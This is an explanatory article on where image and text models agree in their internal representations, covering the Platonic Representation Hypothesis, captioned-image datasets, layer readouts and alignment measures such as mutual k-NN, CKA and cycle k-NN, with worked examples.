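# At what depth vision and language models align, and whether alignment grows with scale

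## What it means for an image model and a text model to agree at a given depth

In research on the internals of neural networks, vision-language alignment is the degree to which an image model and a text model arrange the same items in the same way. The image model receives photographs, and the text model receives captions of those photographs. If photographs that lie close together inside the first network tend to have captions that lie close together inside the second, the two networks are aligned to that extent, even if different teams trained them on different data. (Alignment in this sense has nothing to do with making AI systems follow human intentions, for which AI safety researchers use the same word.)

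Image and text models both transform their input through a series of layers, and the arrangement of the items changes from one layer to the next. A claim that two models agree is therefore incomplete without a specific layer for each.

### One photograph and its caption

DOCCI, a collection of photographs with long descriptions by human writers, contains a picture of a black teddy bear on a light wood floor. The bear leans against a dresser and wears a tiny blue winter hat and a tattered red bow, and a ping pong paddle lies by its arm. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) prints the full caption, which is about 175 words long. Suppose the photograph goes into an image network and the caption into a text network. Studies of many other pictures and sentences indicate how each network would represent the bear at different depths.

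The image network in this research is usually a vision transformer. It cuts the photograph into a grid of small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. It also adds an extra vector, the class token, which belongs to no patch and collects information about the whole picture. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks of identical design, each of which counts as one layer. Inside a block, an operation called attention lets each vector draw on all the others, and a small network then transforms each vector by itself. The network's representation of the bear at a given layer is the list of numbers it holds for the bear there, and many studies use the class token's vector as that representation.

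Those numbers encode different things at different depths. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) ran about 113,000 images through four vision transformers, each with 12 blocks and vectors of 768 numbers. An automatic method then labelled each neuron with the common English word that best fitted the images the neuron responded to most strongly. Colour words dominate the first layer, where 19 neurons in one model were labelled "green". Textures and materials are prominent in the early and middle layers. Objects, animals and plants dominate the late layers, where colour words have almost vanished. So for the bear one would expect black, blue and red early on, something like plush and wood grain halfway, and a toy, a hat and a piece of furniture near the end.

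Dorszewski and colleagues kept only neurons whose labels fit better than the average for their layer, about 310 to 330 out of 768, so more than half of each layer goes undescribed. "Texture" may also be too simple a description of the middle layers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports features there that people find hard to name, including ones for vanishing points and for the narrow space between two objects. But the general order looks solid. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025), a study of the image encoders inside combined vision-language systems, also found local attributes in the shallow layers and object identity in the deep ones. The architecture doesn't force this order, since attention spans the whole image from the first block.

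A language model splits the caption into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes one vector per token at each layer. It is trained to predict the next token from the ones before it. Researchers usually average the token vectors at a layer, which is called mean pooling, to get a single vector for the whole caption.

To test what different layers do, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones. Removing the first layer severely damaged the output, while most interventions deeper in the network preserved 72 to 95% of the original predictions' accuracy. From this and other tests they proposed four stages. The earliest layers join tokens into units, so that "ping", "pong" and "paddle" become one object. The next layers build increasingly semantic features. From about the halfway point the network converts those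 features into candidates for the next token, and the last layers sharpen the choice. At the word "winter" in the bear's caption, then, the late layers mostly encode the prediction that "hat" comes next. Lad and colleagues present the stages as a hypothesis with fuzzy boundaries, and their largest model had only 6.9 billion parameters.

Other evidence is consistent with this. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviews work in which early text layers encode surface facts such as the number of letters or words. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found that multilingual models form a shared space in their middle layers regardless of the input language, which suggests that an Italian caption of the bear would be near the English one there. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested every layer of several language models on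 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. Some intermediate layer nearly always beat the last one, by 2 to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle.

Comparing the last layers of an image network and a text network can mislead, because the image network's last layer may represent "toy bear in a hat" while the text network's is used to choose the next word. Matching layers by number is no better, because networks differ in length. GPT-2 models have from 12 to 48 layers, so layer 12 is the end of the smallest but only a quarter of the way through the largest. Researchers therefore use relative depth, a layer's position divided by the number of layers in its network. This puts networks on one scale, but it does not guarantee that a depth of 0.5 means the same thing in each. Even image networks can differ from one another. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information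 in deep representations* (Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues, 2025) found that the most semantic layers were at the end of one image network but near the middle of another, which had learned to predict an image piece by piece, much as a language model predicts text.

### Comparing spaces that share no axes

At a chosen layer in each network, the bear is represented by a list of numbers, say 768 in the image model and several thousand in the text model. There is no defined distance between the two lists, because they have different lengths and the 37th number in one has no special connection with the 37th number in the other. Cutting them to equal length would not help, because what each position represents is largely an accident of the network's training.

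Relations among items can still be compared despite this problem. If we add two more captioned photographs, a rag doll on a sofa and a mountain road, we can check whether the bear is closer to the doll or to the road in the image layer, then check the same for the three captions in the text layer. The two results are comparable because they concern the same three items. With invented similarities, the image layer might give 0.7 for bear and doll and 0.1 for bear and road, and the text layer 0.5 and 0.2. Although the numbers differ, the bear is closer to the doll than to the road in both layers.

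The kernel of a representation is the set of similarities between every pair of items. For 1,024 captioned photographs, it contains 523,776 distinct pairs. Similarity is usually measured by the inner product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Rotating the whole space changes the vectors but not their inner products, so the kernel doesn't depend on the arbitrary choice of axes. Alignment is then the similarity between two kernels. Another method, used in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (He, Trott and Khosla, 2025), is to fit a linear map from one space to the other, but that map too has to be learned from matched pictures and captions.

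The three photographs also show why depth should matter. At an early image layer, the bear might well be closer to the road than to the doll if the road is dark asphalt between tan verges and the doll is bright pink. At an early text layer, the bear's caption might be closest to other captions of about 175 words. Neither arrangement is wrong, but there is little reason for them to match.

Two image networks both start from pixels. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2015 experiment in which the early layers of image networks were more interchangeable than the later ones, and Dorszewski and colleagues also found that their four models resembled each other most in the early layers. An image model and a text model have no such common starting point, so any agreement between them has to come from what they do with their input.

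### The models that recur

A handful of models supply most of the evidence, and they differ in how much contact with language the image side has had.

- **DINOv2** is a family of vision transformers that learned from 142 million images without labels or captions, by training one copy of the network to match another copy's output for an altered version of the same picture. **DINOv3** is its successor.
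- **MAE**, short for masked autoencoder, learned by filling in hidden parts of images. Almost half of the labelled neurons in its middle layers respond to textures and materials.
- **CLIP** learned from pairs of images and texts from the internet, so its image encoder has had language in its training from the start. It serves mainly as a reference point.
- **BLOOM** is an open multilingual language model, and BLOOMZ is a version with further training on many tasks.
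- **LLaMA** is Meta's family of language models, and OpenLLaMA is an open reproduction of it from public data.
- **Qwen3** is a more recent family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

### Where the question comes from

Current interest in this question began with Huh and colleagues, who proposed that neural networks with different training data, objectives and kinds of input are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of real things. On this view, the photograph of the bear and its caption are two shadows of the same scene, and a good enough learner can recover the scene from either.

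"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives several reasons to expect image and text models to develop similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Larger networks are better able to find the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, which further narrows the possibilities. The paper adds a mathematical argument for an idealised world in which every observation preserves all the information about the event behind it. In that world, models trained to tell which observations occur together learn the same kernel whatever the type of observation, and the kernel records how much more often two events coincide than they would by chance.

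Colour served as a check on real data. Huh and colleagues derived one layout of colours from which pixels occur near each other in images and others from language models' vectors for colour words, and all came out roughly like the layout of human colour perception. (The case is also a warning about the word "low-level". An image network has colour in its first layer, while a text network can reach it only through the meaning of words.)

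The idealised condition fails for captions because they leave things out. Huh and colleagues point out that no description conveys what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that two models can align only up to a ceiling set by the information their inputs share. This seems to me to apply to the bear as well, since 175 words can specify the hat and the bow but hardly the grain of the floor.

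The hypothesis is about representation spaces in general and does not specify a layer. In their experiments, Huh and colleagues compared every layer of each image model with every layer of each language model. They could not tell in advance where agreement would occur, so they kept only the highest score for each pair of models. For a 12-layer image model and a 24-layer language model, they published one of 288 scores. That score can show that the two models agree at some pair of layers, but not whether both layers are late or one is early and the other late.

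Like earlier work, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) takes the maximum score over layers for each of the 204 pairs of models it compares. By then, Acevedo et al. and He et al. had already asked where in the networks the agreement arises. Herbst et al. have since published full grids of scores comparing the layers of one model with the layers of the other.

Depth also affects how strongly vision-language agreement supports an older idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, proposed that a small summary of a physical system captures everything about it that matters far away, and that human concepts correspond to these summaries. A gear contains a vast number of atoms, yet the rest of the gearbox responds only to its angle of rotation. If the hypothesis is right, a wide range of learning systems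 should arrive at roughly the concepts humans use. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, lists the Platonic paper. Agreement confined to layers that encode objects and scenes would mean that two systems with very different inputs had formed similar categories, as the hypothesis predicts. Agreement at layers close to pixels or word forms could have a more trivial cause, such as cluttered pictures getting longer captions. A language model almost inevitably picks up human categories from human writing, so a match with DINOv2, which was trained without captions, is stronger evidence than a match with CLIP, which was trained with them.

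Two questions are therefore open: at which depths the two networks agree, and whether their agreement grows as models become larger and better at language. Huh and colleagues reported in 2024 that it does, but *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found the trend much weaker when neighbours were searched for among a million items instead of 1,024.

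## Choosing the images, captions and layer readouts

Before scoring any pair of layers, a researcher has to choose a set of captioned images and decide how to turn each layer's output into one vector per image or caption. Both choices affect the score, sometimes more than the choice of model does.

### Four sets of captioned images

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pairs from WIT, the Wikipedia-based Image Text dataset, and several later studies kept the same sample. WIT's captions come from Wikipedia and often name a thing without describing it. One caption is "Poolbeg generating station after being closed down", which leaves out the building's shape, its colour and the weather. Others are nearly empty. *Back into Plato's Cave* collected about 3.6 million English WIT pairs and removed repeated images, which left 2.5 million pairs. Among these, "coat of arms" was still the caption of 2,716 pictures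 and "Town hall" of 2,361. Repeated images are a problem because two copies with the same caption will be neighbours in almost any pair of models, good or bad.

The other three sets have cleaner text. CC3M is a collection of web images, which Herbst and colleagues used with short machine-written captions from the DreamLIP project. COCO has about 123,000 photographs of everyday scenes, each with five short captions written by people. DOCCI, the source of the teddy bear, has long descriptions written by people.

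Herbst and colleagues tested three systems trained on images and text together, comparing each system's image vectors with its own text vectors. They measured alignment with mutual k-NN, the share of an item's k nearest neighbours that two representations have in common. With k = 10 and 1,024 items, unrelated representations would score about 0.01.

| System | WIT | COCO | DOCCI |
|---|---|---|---|
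| CLIP | 0.199 | 0.317 | 0.292 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.079 | 0.285 | 0.258 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 0.218 | 0.407 | 0.445 |

All three systems score lowest on WIT, and SigLIP 2 scores more than three times as high on COCO as on WIT. Sampling noise can't explain these gaps, since scores from repeated draws of COCO and DOCCI had standard deviations of 0.005 or less, though the WIT sample is fixed and has no such estimate. Only the third system does better on DOCCI than on COCO. A likely reason is that the text encoders of CLIP and SigLIP 2 accept at most 77 and 64 tokens respectively, so Herbst and colleagues had to cut longer descriptions into chunks and average the results.

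The datasets differ in their pictures as well as their captions, though, so the table can't tell us which of the two matters.

### Longer captions and better captions

Three experiments kept the images fixed and changed only the text. In one, Huh and colleagues used a language model to summarise the very detailed captions in the Densely Captioned Images dataset (DCI) to various lengths. Average alignment rose with caption length.

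Herbst and colleagues did much the same with DOCCI, using Qwen3-8B to shorten each description to about 75, 50, 25 or 10% of its length. They prompted the model to leave out secondary details instead of packing them into fewer words. Scores fell as the captions got shorter, but the ranking of the model pairs hardly changed. Some variation in caption length is therefore acceptable in a study that only compares which of two pairs agrees more, but not in one that reports an absolute level of agreement.

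The percentages are rough. The bear's original caption has 177 words and its "10%" version has 35, or about 20%. The short version still mentions the hat, the bow, the paddle, a cube game and the light on the floor. A typical COCO caption has 10 to 15 words. If the bear is representative, even the shortest DOCCI captions in this experiment were fairly detailed, so the experiment provides little evidence about very short text.

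*Back into Plato's Cave* used Google's Gemini model to write new captions for the 1,024 WIT images at seven lengths, from one sentence of under 15 words to more than 1,000 words. It then compared DINOv2 with 12 language models on two measures that use all pairs of items, not only near neighbours. RSA, the rank correlation between two models' lists of pairwise distances, rose from 0.48 to 0.64 as the captions got longer. CKA, a score from 0 to 1 that compares all pairwise similarities, rose from 0.66 to 0.82. Both levelled off by about 250 words.

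The original Wikipedia captions scored below every set of Gemini captions, including the single sentences, so length alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Comparisons between language models suggest that text quality contributed. The models' RSA with one another was 0.92 to 0.99 on the Gemini captions, but it fell to 0.75 on the original captions for two models from different families. These comparisons involved no image model, so the disagreement must come from how the language models process the captions. Low scores on WIT are therefore partly due to the Wikipedia captions.

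Machine captions have a drawback of their own. Gemini processes images, so its captions contain one network's selection of what is worth mentioning, in one uniform style. Some of the gain could come from that uniformity, or from the text model in effect receiving another vision model's reading of the picture. The DOCCI result is some reassurance, because there people wrote the originals and detail still raised the scores. (Caption quality may also decide whether alignment grows with language ability, a question for a later section.)

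### From a layer to a single vector

For the image model, Huh and colleagues, Herbst and colleagues and *Back into Plato's Cave* all use the class token at each layer. This is convenient, but it may understate alignment in early layers. The class token enters the first block with the same value for every picture and gathers information from the patches only through attention. A low score in the first few layers may therefore mean that the class token has not yet picked up information the patches already contain. Averaging the patch vectors is an alternative.

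The readout is harder to choose for text. In the language models used here, attention covers only the current and earlier tokens, so at the word "black" in the bear's caption the network has no information about what is black. Only the last token can draw on the whole caption, but Huh and colleagues found no strong alignment signal when they used it alone. A plausible reason is that its vector mostly serves to predict what follows the caption, which has little to do with the picture. When they placed the caption in a prompt that ended just before the model would name the subject of the image, the last token showed trends similar to those from mean pooling. Its scores were slightly lower than those from mean pooling, which became the usual choice.

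Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, compared the readouts using the final layers of Qwen3-14B and DINOv2 on WIT. The overlap among ten nearest neighbours was 0.078 with mean pooling and 0.062 with the last token, but the last token did slightly better in a clustering test. So the advantage of mean pooling is small, at least for this newer model.

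A third readout gave higher alignment than both. Wang and colleagues prompted the model to imagine seeing what the caption described, let it generate 128 tokens, and averaged the vectors of those tokens. The neighbour overlap rose to 0.121, and CKA was 0.410, compared with 0.184 for the prompt tokens. The gain may come from information the model adds to the caption. For the Poolbeg caption, Qwen3-14B generated text identifying Poolbeg as a power station in Dublin, which the caption doesn't mention. This readout therefore reflects both the caption and what the model has learned about its subject, which should help most when captions give little detail.

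Another result from Wang and colleagues matters more for questions about depth. Intermediate layers of the language model aligned best with DINOv2 when the readout used prompt tokens, but late layers aligned best when it used generated tokens. Wang and colleagues don't settle why. Any claim that alignment peaks at a certain depth is therefore specific to the readout used.

Transformers tend to develop outliers, a few entries in a vector that are far larger than the rest. Take two captions with the invented vectors (1, 0, 50) and (0, 1, 50). They differ in everything except the outlier, but the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9996, so they look almost identical. Capping every entry at 1 changes the vectors to (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) and lowers the cosine to 0.5. Huh and colleagues cap entries at the 95th percentile for this reason. They also divide each vector by its length, so that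 a vector can't have high similarity to everything just by being long.

Papers handle capping and normalisation differently. Wang and colleagues cap first, then normalise. The main text of *Back into Plato's Cave* gives the opposite order, but its appendix matches Wang and colleagues. He and colleagues, who fit linear maps between models, instead rescale each feature to a common mean and spread.

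### Several captions for one picture

So far each image has had one caption, but any picture can be described in many ways, and most descriptions fit many pictures. Two studies relaxed the one-to-one pairing, and their results seem to contradict each other.

He et al. averaged the vectors of several COCO captions of the same photograph and measured linear predictivity, which is how well a regularised linear map from one model's vectors predicts the other's on held-out items. Scores rose with each human caption they added. After using all five, they added paraphrases by Gemini, and the score for predicting text from images kept rising until about ten captions. Averaging several synthetic images of one caption also helped, up to about seven images, especially for predicting images from text. When they shuffled the captions among the photographs, scores stayed near zero however many vectors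 they averaged, so averaging doesn't create agreement by itself.

The pattern held on a second dataset, Flickr8k, and with CKA as the measure. The CKA check is weaker evidence because He and colleagues used the standard, biased form, and Wang and colleagues show that just adding noise to the vectors can raise its score. But Wang and colleagues also found a similar benefit from averaging when they used a corrected form of CKA. They combined the text vectors for three different regions of one DCI image, and the combined vectors aligned better with the image model than any of the three did alone.

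*Back into Plato's Cave* instead added the alternatives as separate items to the gallery, the set in which a model's neighbours are sought. Its data came from CycleReward, which has 11 generated captions for each real image and 12 generated images for each text prompt. Adding images lowered mutual k-NN (k = 10) between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA from 0.119 to 0.012, and adding captions lowered it from 0.110 to 0.008. The score also fell on real WIT data, with up to five pictures per caption or five captions per picture.

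The bear shows how both results can be true. Suppose we add 11 more photographs of it to the gallery, all with the same caption. The original photograph's ten nearest neighbours will probably all be other photographs of the bear. Because the researchers counted identical captions once, the text model has only one caption for the bear, and that caption's ten nearest neighbours must describe other scenes, such as the rag doll on the sofa. The overlap then drops to zero, although neither model has changed and both still place the bear near the doll. With 11 captions per image, each caption has ten others from the same image, enough to fill all ten neighbour places.

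Averaging avoids this because it leaves one item per scene, and it also removes some noise. As a simple model, suppose a caption's vector is the sum of a part that depends on the scene and a part that depends on the wording. If the wording parts are independent, averaging ten captions cuts their variance to a tenth, and averaging fifteen cuts it only to a fifteenth. The benefit of adding captions should therefore plateau, and it should do so sooner when a single model writes the paraphrases, because they aren't independent.

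Other measurements in *Back into Plato's Cave* support this reading. On the same CycleReward vectors, CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 as images were added and between 0.47 and 0.50 as captions were added, and RSA was about as steady. A variant of mutual k-NN that counts all versions of a scene as one item, and lets the neighbourhood grow with the gallery, was stable too. The tenfold fall is therefore a limitation of the usual score on such data, as the paper itself concludes, and no evidence that the models disagree about the scenes. (The size of the gallery has an effect of its own even when every image has one caption, which a later section takes up.)

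### What to check before comparing two scores

- The dataset, the number of pairs, how the study handled duplicates, and whether it repeated the measurement on fresh samples.
- Who or what wrote the captions, and their actual length in words, which may differ from the length a prompt asked for.
- Whether each image has one caption or several, and whether the study averaged them or kept them as separate items.
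- The image readout (class token or average of patches) and the text readout (last token, caption average or average of generated tokens), along with any prompt around the caption.
- The cap on outliers, the normalisation, and their order.
- How the study numbers layers. Some software counts the input to the first block as a layer, and some counts from zero. In a network of 24 blocks, "layer 21" is at a relative depth of 0.88 if the first block is number 1 and 0.92 if it is number 0.
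- Whether every candidate is a single layer. Huh and colleagues also included vectors made by joining features together, and a best score from those would not belong to any one depth.
- Whether the image model learned from text. In Huh and colleagues' comparison, CLIP aligned with language models more closely than image models trained without captions did, and it lost some of that alignment after further training to classify images.

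## Scoring one pair of layers

Once a researcher has chosen the items and the readouts, each layer can be represented as a table of numbers, with one row per photograph for the image layer and one row per caption for the text layer. An alignment measure turns the two tables into a single score. About half a dozen measures are in common use, and they can lead to quite different conclusions about the same two layers. Six captioned photographs are enough to show how most of them work.

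### Counting shared neighbours

To calculate mutual k-NN, start with one item. List the k photographs closest to its photograph at the image layer, and the k captions closest to its caption at the text layer. The item's overlap is the number of items on both lists, divided by k. The score for the two layers is the average overlap across all n items:

mutual k-NN = (1/n) × Σᵢ |Nᵢ(image) ∩ Nᵢ(text)| / k

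Here Nᵢ(image) and Nᵢ(text) are the two lists for item i.

Suppose the six photographs form two well-separated triangles, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, while their captions are evenly spaced around a circle in the order 1, 2, 3, 6, 5, 4. With k = 2, the lists are as follows.

| Item | Nearest photographs | Nearest captions | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 | 2, 4 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 1 |
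| 3 | 1, 2 | 2, 6 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 5, 6 | 1, 5 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 4, 6 | 4, 6 | 1 |
| 6 | 4, 5 | 3, 5 | 1/2 |

The overlaps add up to 4, so the score is 4/6, or 0.67. The mismatches come from the two places where the circle joins the triangles, between captions 1 and 4 and between captions 3 and 6.

Unrelated layers would also get a fairly high score here. Each photograph's list holds two of the five other items, so a caption neighbour picked at random has a 2 in 5 chance of being on it, and the expected score is 0.4. The same reasoning gives k/(n − 1) for any k and n, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

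With the usual k = 10 and n = 1,024, the chance score is about 0.01, at which about nine items in ten would share no neighbours. The highest score Herbst and colleagues found between DINOv3 and Qwen3-8B on WIT was 0.143, which means that an average item had about 1.4 shared neighbours out of ten. This is about 15 times chance and far too high to be luck, since chance scores would vary by only about 0.001 if the items' overlaps were independent. Most of the neighbours still differ, however. For comparison, Herbst and colleagues got about 0.5 for many pairs of layers from two language models.

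*Back into Plato's Cave* gives a correction for chance, (s − k/n)/(1 − k/n), where s is the raw score. The correction makes little difference at this gallery size, lowering 0.143 to 0.135.

A neighbour counts as "mutual" if both layers list it for the same item, even if that item isn't on the neighbour's own list. Huh and colleagues describe the measure in one place as intersection over union, but their formula divides the number of shared neighbours by k. With 1.4 shared neighbours out of ten, intersection over union would be 0.075, about half the 0.14 that the formula gives.

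Mutual k-NN is symmetric, since swapping the two models leaves the overlaps unchanged. It doesn't depend on the order of the neighbours within a list, on how close they are, or on how anything outside the lists is arranged. It is therefore a local measure, but how local depends on the gallery. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the closest 1%, and they may not be very close. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, the cosine similarity between a WIT caption and its nearest neighbour at an OpenLLaMA layer averaged 0.50 in the small gallery, compared with 0.76 in a gallery of a million. A high score in the small gallery can therefore reflect agreement about broad subject matter, such as ships or churches, without agreement about finer distinctions.

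### Comparing all pairs at once

CKA and RSA use every pair of items, including the 99% or so that mutual k-NN leaves out.

CKA starts from the kernels of the two layers, written out as tables: K for the photographs and L for the captions. The first step is to centre each one: from every entry, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add the mean of the whole table. This removes any similarity that all the items have in common, which would otherwise make almost any two kernels look alike. With K̄ and L̄ for the centred kernels,

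CKA = Σᵢⱼ K̄ᵢⱼ L̄ᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ K̄ᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ L̄ᵢⱼ²)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two kernels, if we treat each as one long list of numbers. It equals 1 when the kernels are proportional.

In the six-item example, let two photographs have a similarity of 0.8 if they are in the same triangle and 0 if they are not. The similarity of two captions is the cosine of the angle between them on the circle, which is 0.5 for adjacent captions, −0.5 for captions two places apart and −1 for opposite ones. CKA is then 0.68.

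Rotating a layer's whole space or scaling it evenly leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching it in one direction changes the score. Because CKA multiplies the two layers' similarities, the largest ones count most, and a few broad contrasts, such as indoor versus outdoor scenes, can dominate the score.

RSA instead ranks the pairs of items by distance in each layer and correlates the two sets of ranks. The six items make 15 pairs, and their RSA is 0.51. Only the order of the distances matters. RSA also gives all pairs equal weight. In a large gallery, nearly all pairs are of unrelated items, so two layers could differ on most near neighbours and still have a high RSA.

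Both measures are symmetric and global, but they can give very different results. *Back into Plato's Cave* compared DINOv2 with 12 language models on captioned ImageNet photographs. Vision-language agreement was 83 to 92% as high as agreement between pairs of vision models in CKA, but only 51 to 58% as high in RSA. Reporting only one of these results would give a misleading idea of the gap between images and text.

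If the triangles are loosened so that the similarity within each falls from 0.8 to 0.4, mutual k-NN and RSA don't change, because the order of the distances stays the same. CKA rises from 0.68 to 0.74. Most of this increase comes from a change in the chance level, which is worked out below, rather than from the layers becoming more alike.

### CKNNA, cycle k-NN and linear predictivity

Huh and colleagues proposed CKNNA (centered kernel nearest-neighbor alignment) as a bridge between CKA and mutual k-NN. It uses the same products of centred similarities as CKA, but adds them up only for pairs in which item j is among the k nearest neighbours of item i in both layers. Call this sum A(K, L). Then

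CKNNA = A(K, L) / √(A(K, K) × A(L, L))

If k is as large as the gallery, the sum covers every pair of different items, and CKNNA is essentially CKA. If instead we replace every similarity by 1, the formula only counts shared neighbours, and it becomes mutual k-NN. In the six-item example CKNNA is 0.67, the same as mutual k-NN, because all neighbours within a layer are equally similar. With real data the two differ, since CKNNA also depends on how similar the shared neighbours are. It is symmetric and, for small k, local. (Implementations vary. Huh and colleagues centre the kernels before selecting neighbours, while Gröger and colleagues select first and centre afterwards, so scores from the two needn't match.)

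Cycle k-NN starts at item i, moves to the k items with the nearest captions, and from each of those moves to the k items with the nearest photographs. Item i succeeds if any of these paths leads back to it, and the score is the share of items that succeed. For example, item 1 can return to itself through item 2, because caption 2 is a neighbour of caption 1 and photograph 1 is a neighbour of photograph 2. Every item in the six-item example returns to itself, so the score is 1.

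Gröger and colleagues describe cycle k-NN as a stricter test than mutual k-NN, but high scores are easier to get because only one of the k trips has to succeed. Chance is 0.7 in the example. With k = 10 and n = 1,024 it is roughly 0.09, almost ten times the chance level of mutual k-NN, so a score of 0.5 means something very different on each measure. Like mutual k-NN, cycle k-NN is local and uses distances only to decide which points are neighbours.

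Cycle k-NN isn't symmetric, because stepping through the photographs first can give a different score. If item 1 returns by way of item 2 in one direction, item 2 returns by way of item 1 in the other, so both directions contain the same successful pairs. The scores differ only when those pairs start from a different number of distinct items. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis*, relate this asymmetry to density, with a return more likely when the first step goes through a space with tight, coherent neighbourhoods. In their synthetic data, a difference in density was enough to produce the asymmetry. They also use the asymmetry to argue that vision models move towards language, a claim that belongs with the evidence on depth.

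Linear predictivity, the main measure of He and colleagues, asks whether one layer's vectors can be computed from the other's. Let X be the table of image vectors and Y the table of text vectors. Ridge regression finds the matrix W that minimises

‖XW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large coefficients, with a strength set by λ. He and colleagues chose λ by cross-validation from values between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁸. They split the items into five parts, predicted each part with a map fitted to the other four, and correlated the predicted and actual values of each entry in the target vectors. The score is the average of these correlations.

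The penalty and the held-out items are essential because a map from 4,096 numbers to 768 has over three million coefficients, and with only 800 training items it could fit even random targets perfectly. It would fail to predict random targets for held-out items, so the chance score is about zero.

Linear predictivity isn't symmetric either, since one layer can contain everything needed to predict the other without the reverse being true. If the triangles in the example were very tight, a caption's position on the circle would largely predict which triangle its photograph is in, but the triangle would only narrow the caption's position to half the circle. The measure is global because a single map has to work for all items. It is also the least sensitive to shape, since the map can rotate, stretch or discard directions, so two layers with different nearest neighbours can still predict each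 other well.

### Why neighbours, and what they miss

Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend of alignment, even between models of the same kind. They argued that CKA is too strict for their purpose because it depends on the precise similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. It may not matter whether two models agree about such pairs, and mutual k-NN leaves them out.

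This is a sensible reason, but it limits what a high score can support. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) orders the measures by how much information they use. The distances between all items determine the order of those distances. That order determines how the other items rank by closeness to any given item, and this ranking determines the item's k nearest neighbours. None of these steps can be reversed. The idealised learners in the Platonic argument agree on all distances, but the main evidence for the hypothesis concerns neighbours, which carry less information.

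Two layers could share neighbours even if their distances to those neighbours differ. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* tested this by weighting each shared neighbour by how well the two distances match. The weight is exp(−|log(a/b)|/τ), where a and b are the distances in the two layers, each divided by the 90th percentile of distances in its own layer. A smaller τ penalises mismatches more heavily. If a is 0.50 and b is 0.55, for example, the shared neighbour counts as 0.91 with τ = 1, 0.39 with τ = 0.1 and almost nothing with τ = 0.01.

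Averaged over 204 pairs of vision and language models, the weighted score was 85.6% of the unweighted one at τ = 1, 39.2% at τ = 0.1 and 5.8% at τ = 0.01. The last number looks like a collapse, but at that setting a mismatch of 0.7% already halves the weight. All three percentages are about what one would expect if the distances to shared neighbours typically differed by 15 to 20%. That is a real disagreement but a moderate one. (It isn't clear how impressive it is either, since distances to near neighbours may not vary much in the first place.)

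Gröger and colleagues concluded that models agree on which items are neighbours but not on how close they are. They measured alignment using a version of CKA with a narrow kernel, in which similarity is exp(−distance²/2σ²) with σ = 0.1, and found none after correcting for chance. I find this test less convincing, because the kernel seems too narrow for the data. *Back into Plato's Cave* reports an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 in DINOv2 between a WIT photograph and its nearest neighbour. For vectors of length 1, that makes the squared distance 0.4 and the kernel value about two billionths. With almost every off-diagonal entry of the kernel matrix that close to zero, the matrix contains hardly any information for comparing two layers.

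A mismatch in distances can also have a harmless cause. Shi and colleagues analysed two idealised learners that train on the same data with different objectives. Both learners rank the distances between items in the same order, but one compresses the large distances. If the first learner has squared distances of 0.5 and 1, the second might have 1.26 and 1.73. Their neighbour lists are identical, yet CKA is below 1. This counts as disagreement if the question is about the exact shape of the space, but not if it is about which items belong together.

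*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* tried to measure global structure without using the distances themselves, by comparing minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of n − 1 links that joins all n items with the smallest total length, and the score is the share of links that two layers' trees have in common. Across the 204 model pairs, this score had a rank correlation of 0.968 with mutual k-NN, which the paper interprets as agreement at the global scale as well as the local one. However, a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of those shared between vision and language models, so most of the tree score repeats mutual k-NN with k = 1.

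### How width raises CKA by chance

Mutual k-NN has a chance level of k/(n − 1) whatever the layers' width, d (the number of values a layer outputs for each input), because its neighbour lists always contain k items. The chance level of CKA depends on both d and n. Gröger and colleagues call the dependence on d the width confounder.

It is easiest to see in another form of the CKA formula. With ordinary inner products as similarities, CKA equals the sum of the squared covariances between every number in one layer and every number in the other, divided by a similar quantity for each layer on its own:

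CKA = ‖C‖² / (‖Sx‖ × ‖Sy‖)

C holds the covariances between the layers, Sx and Sy hold those within each layer, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

Now suppose that the two layers are unrelated, and that all their numbers are independent with mean 0 and variance 1.

1. The true covariance between any number in one layer and any number in the other is zero. An estimate from n items is never exactly zero, though, and its expected square is 1/(n − 1).
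2. C has dx × dy entries, where dx and dy are the two widths. Squares can't cancel out, so the expected value of ‖C‖² is dx × dy/(n − 1).
3. If n is much larger than the widths, Sx is close to a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so ‖Sx‖ is about √dx. In the same way, ‖Sy‖ is about √dy.
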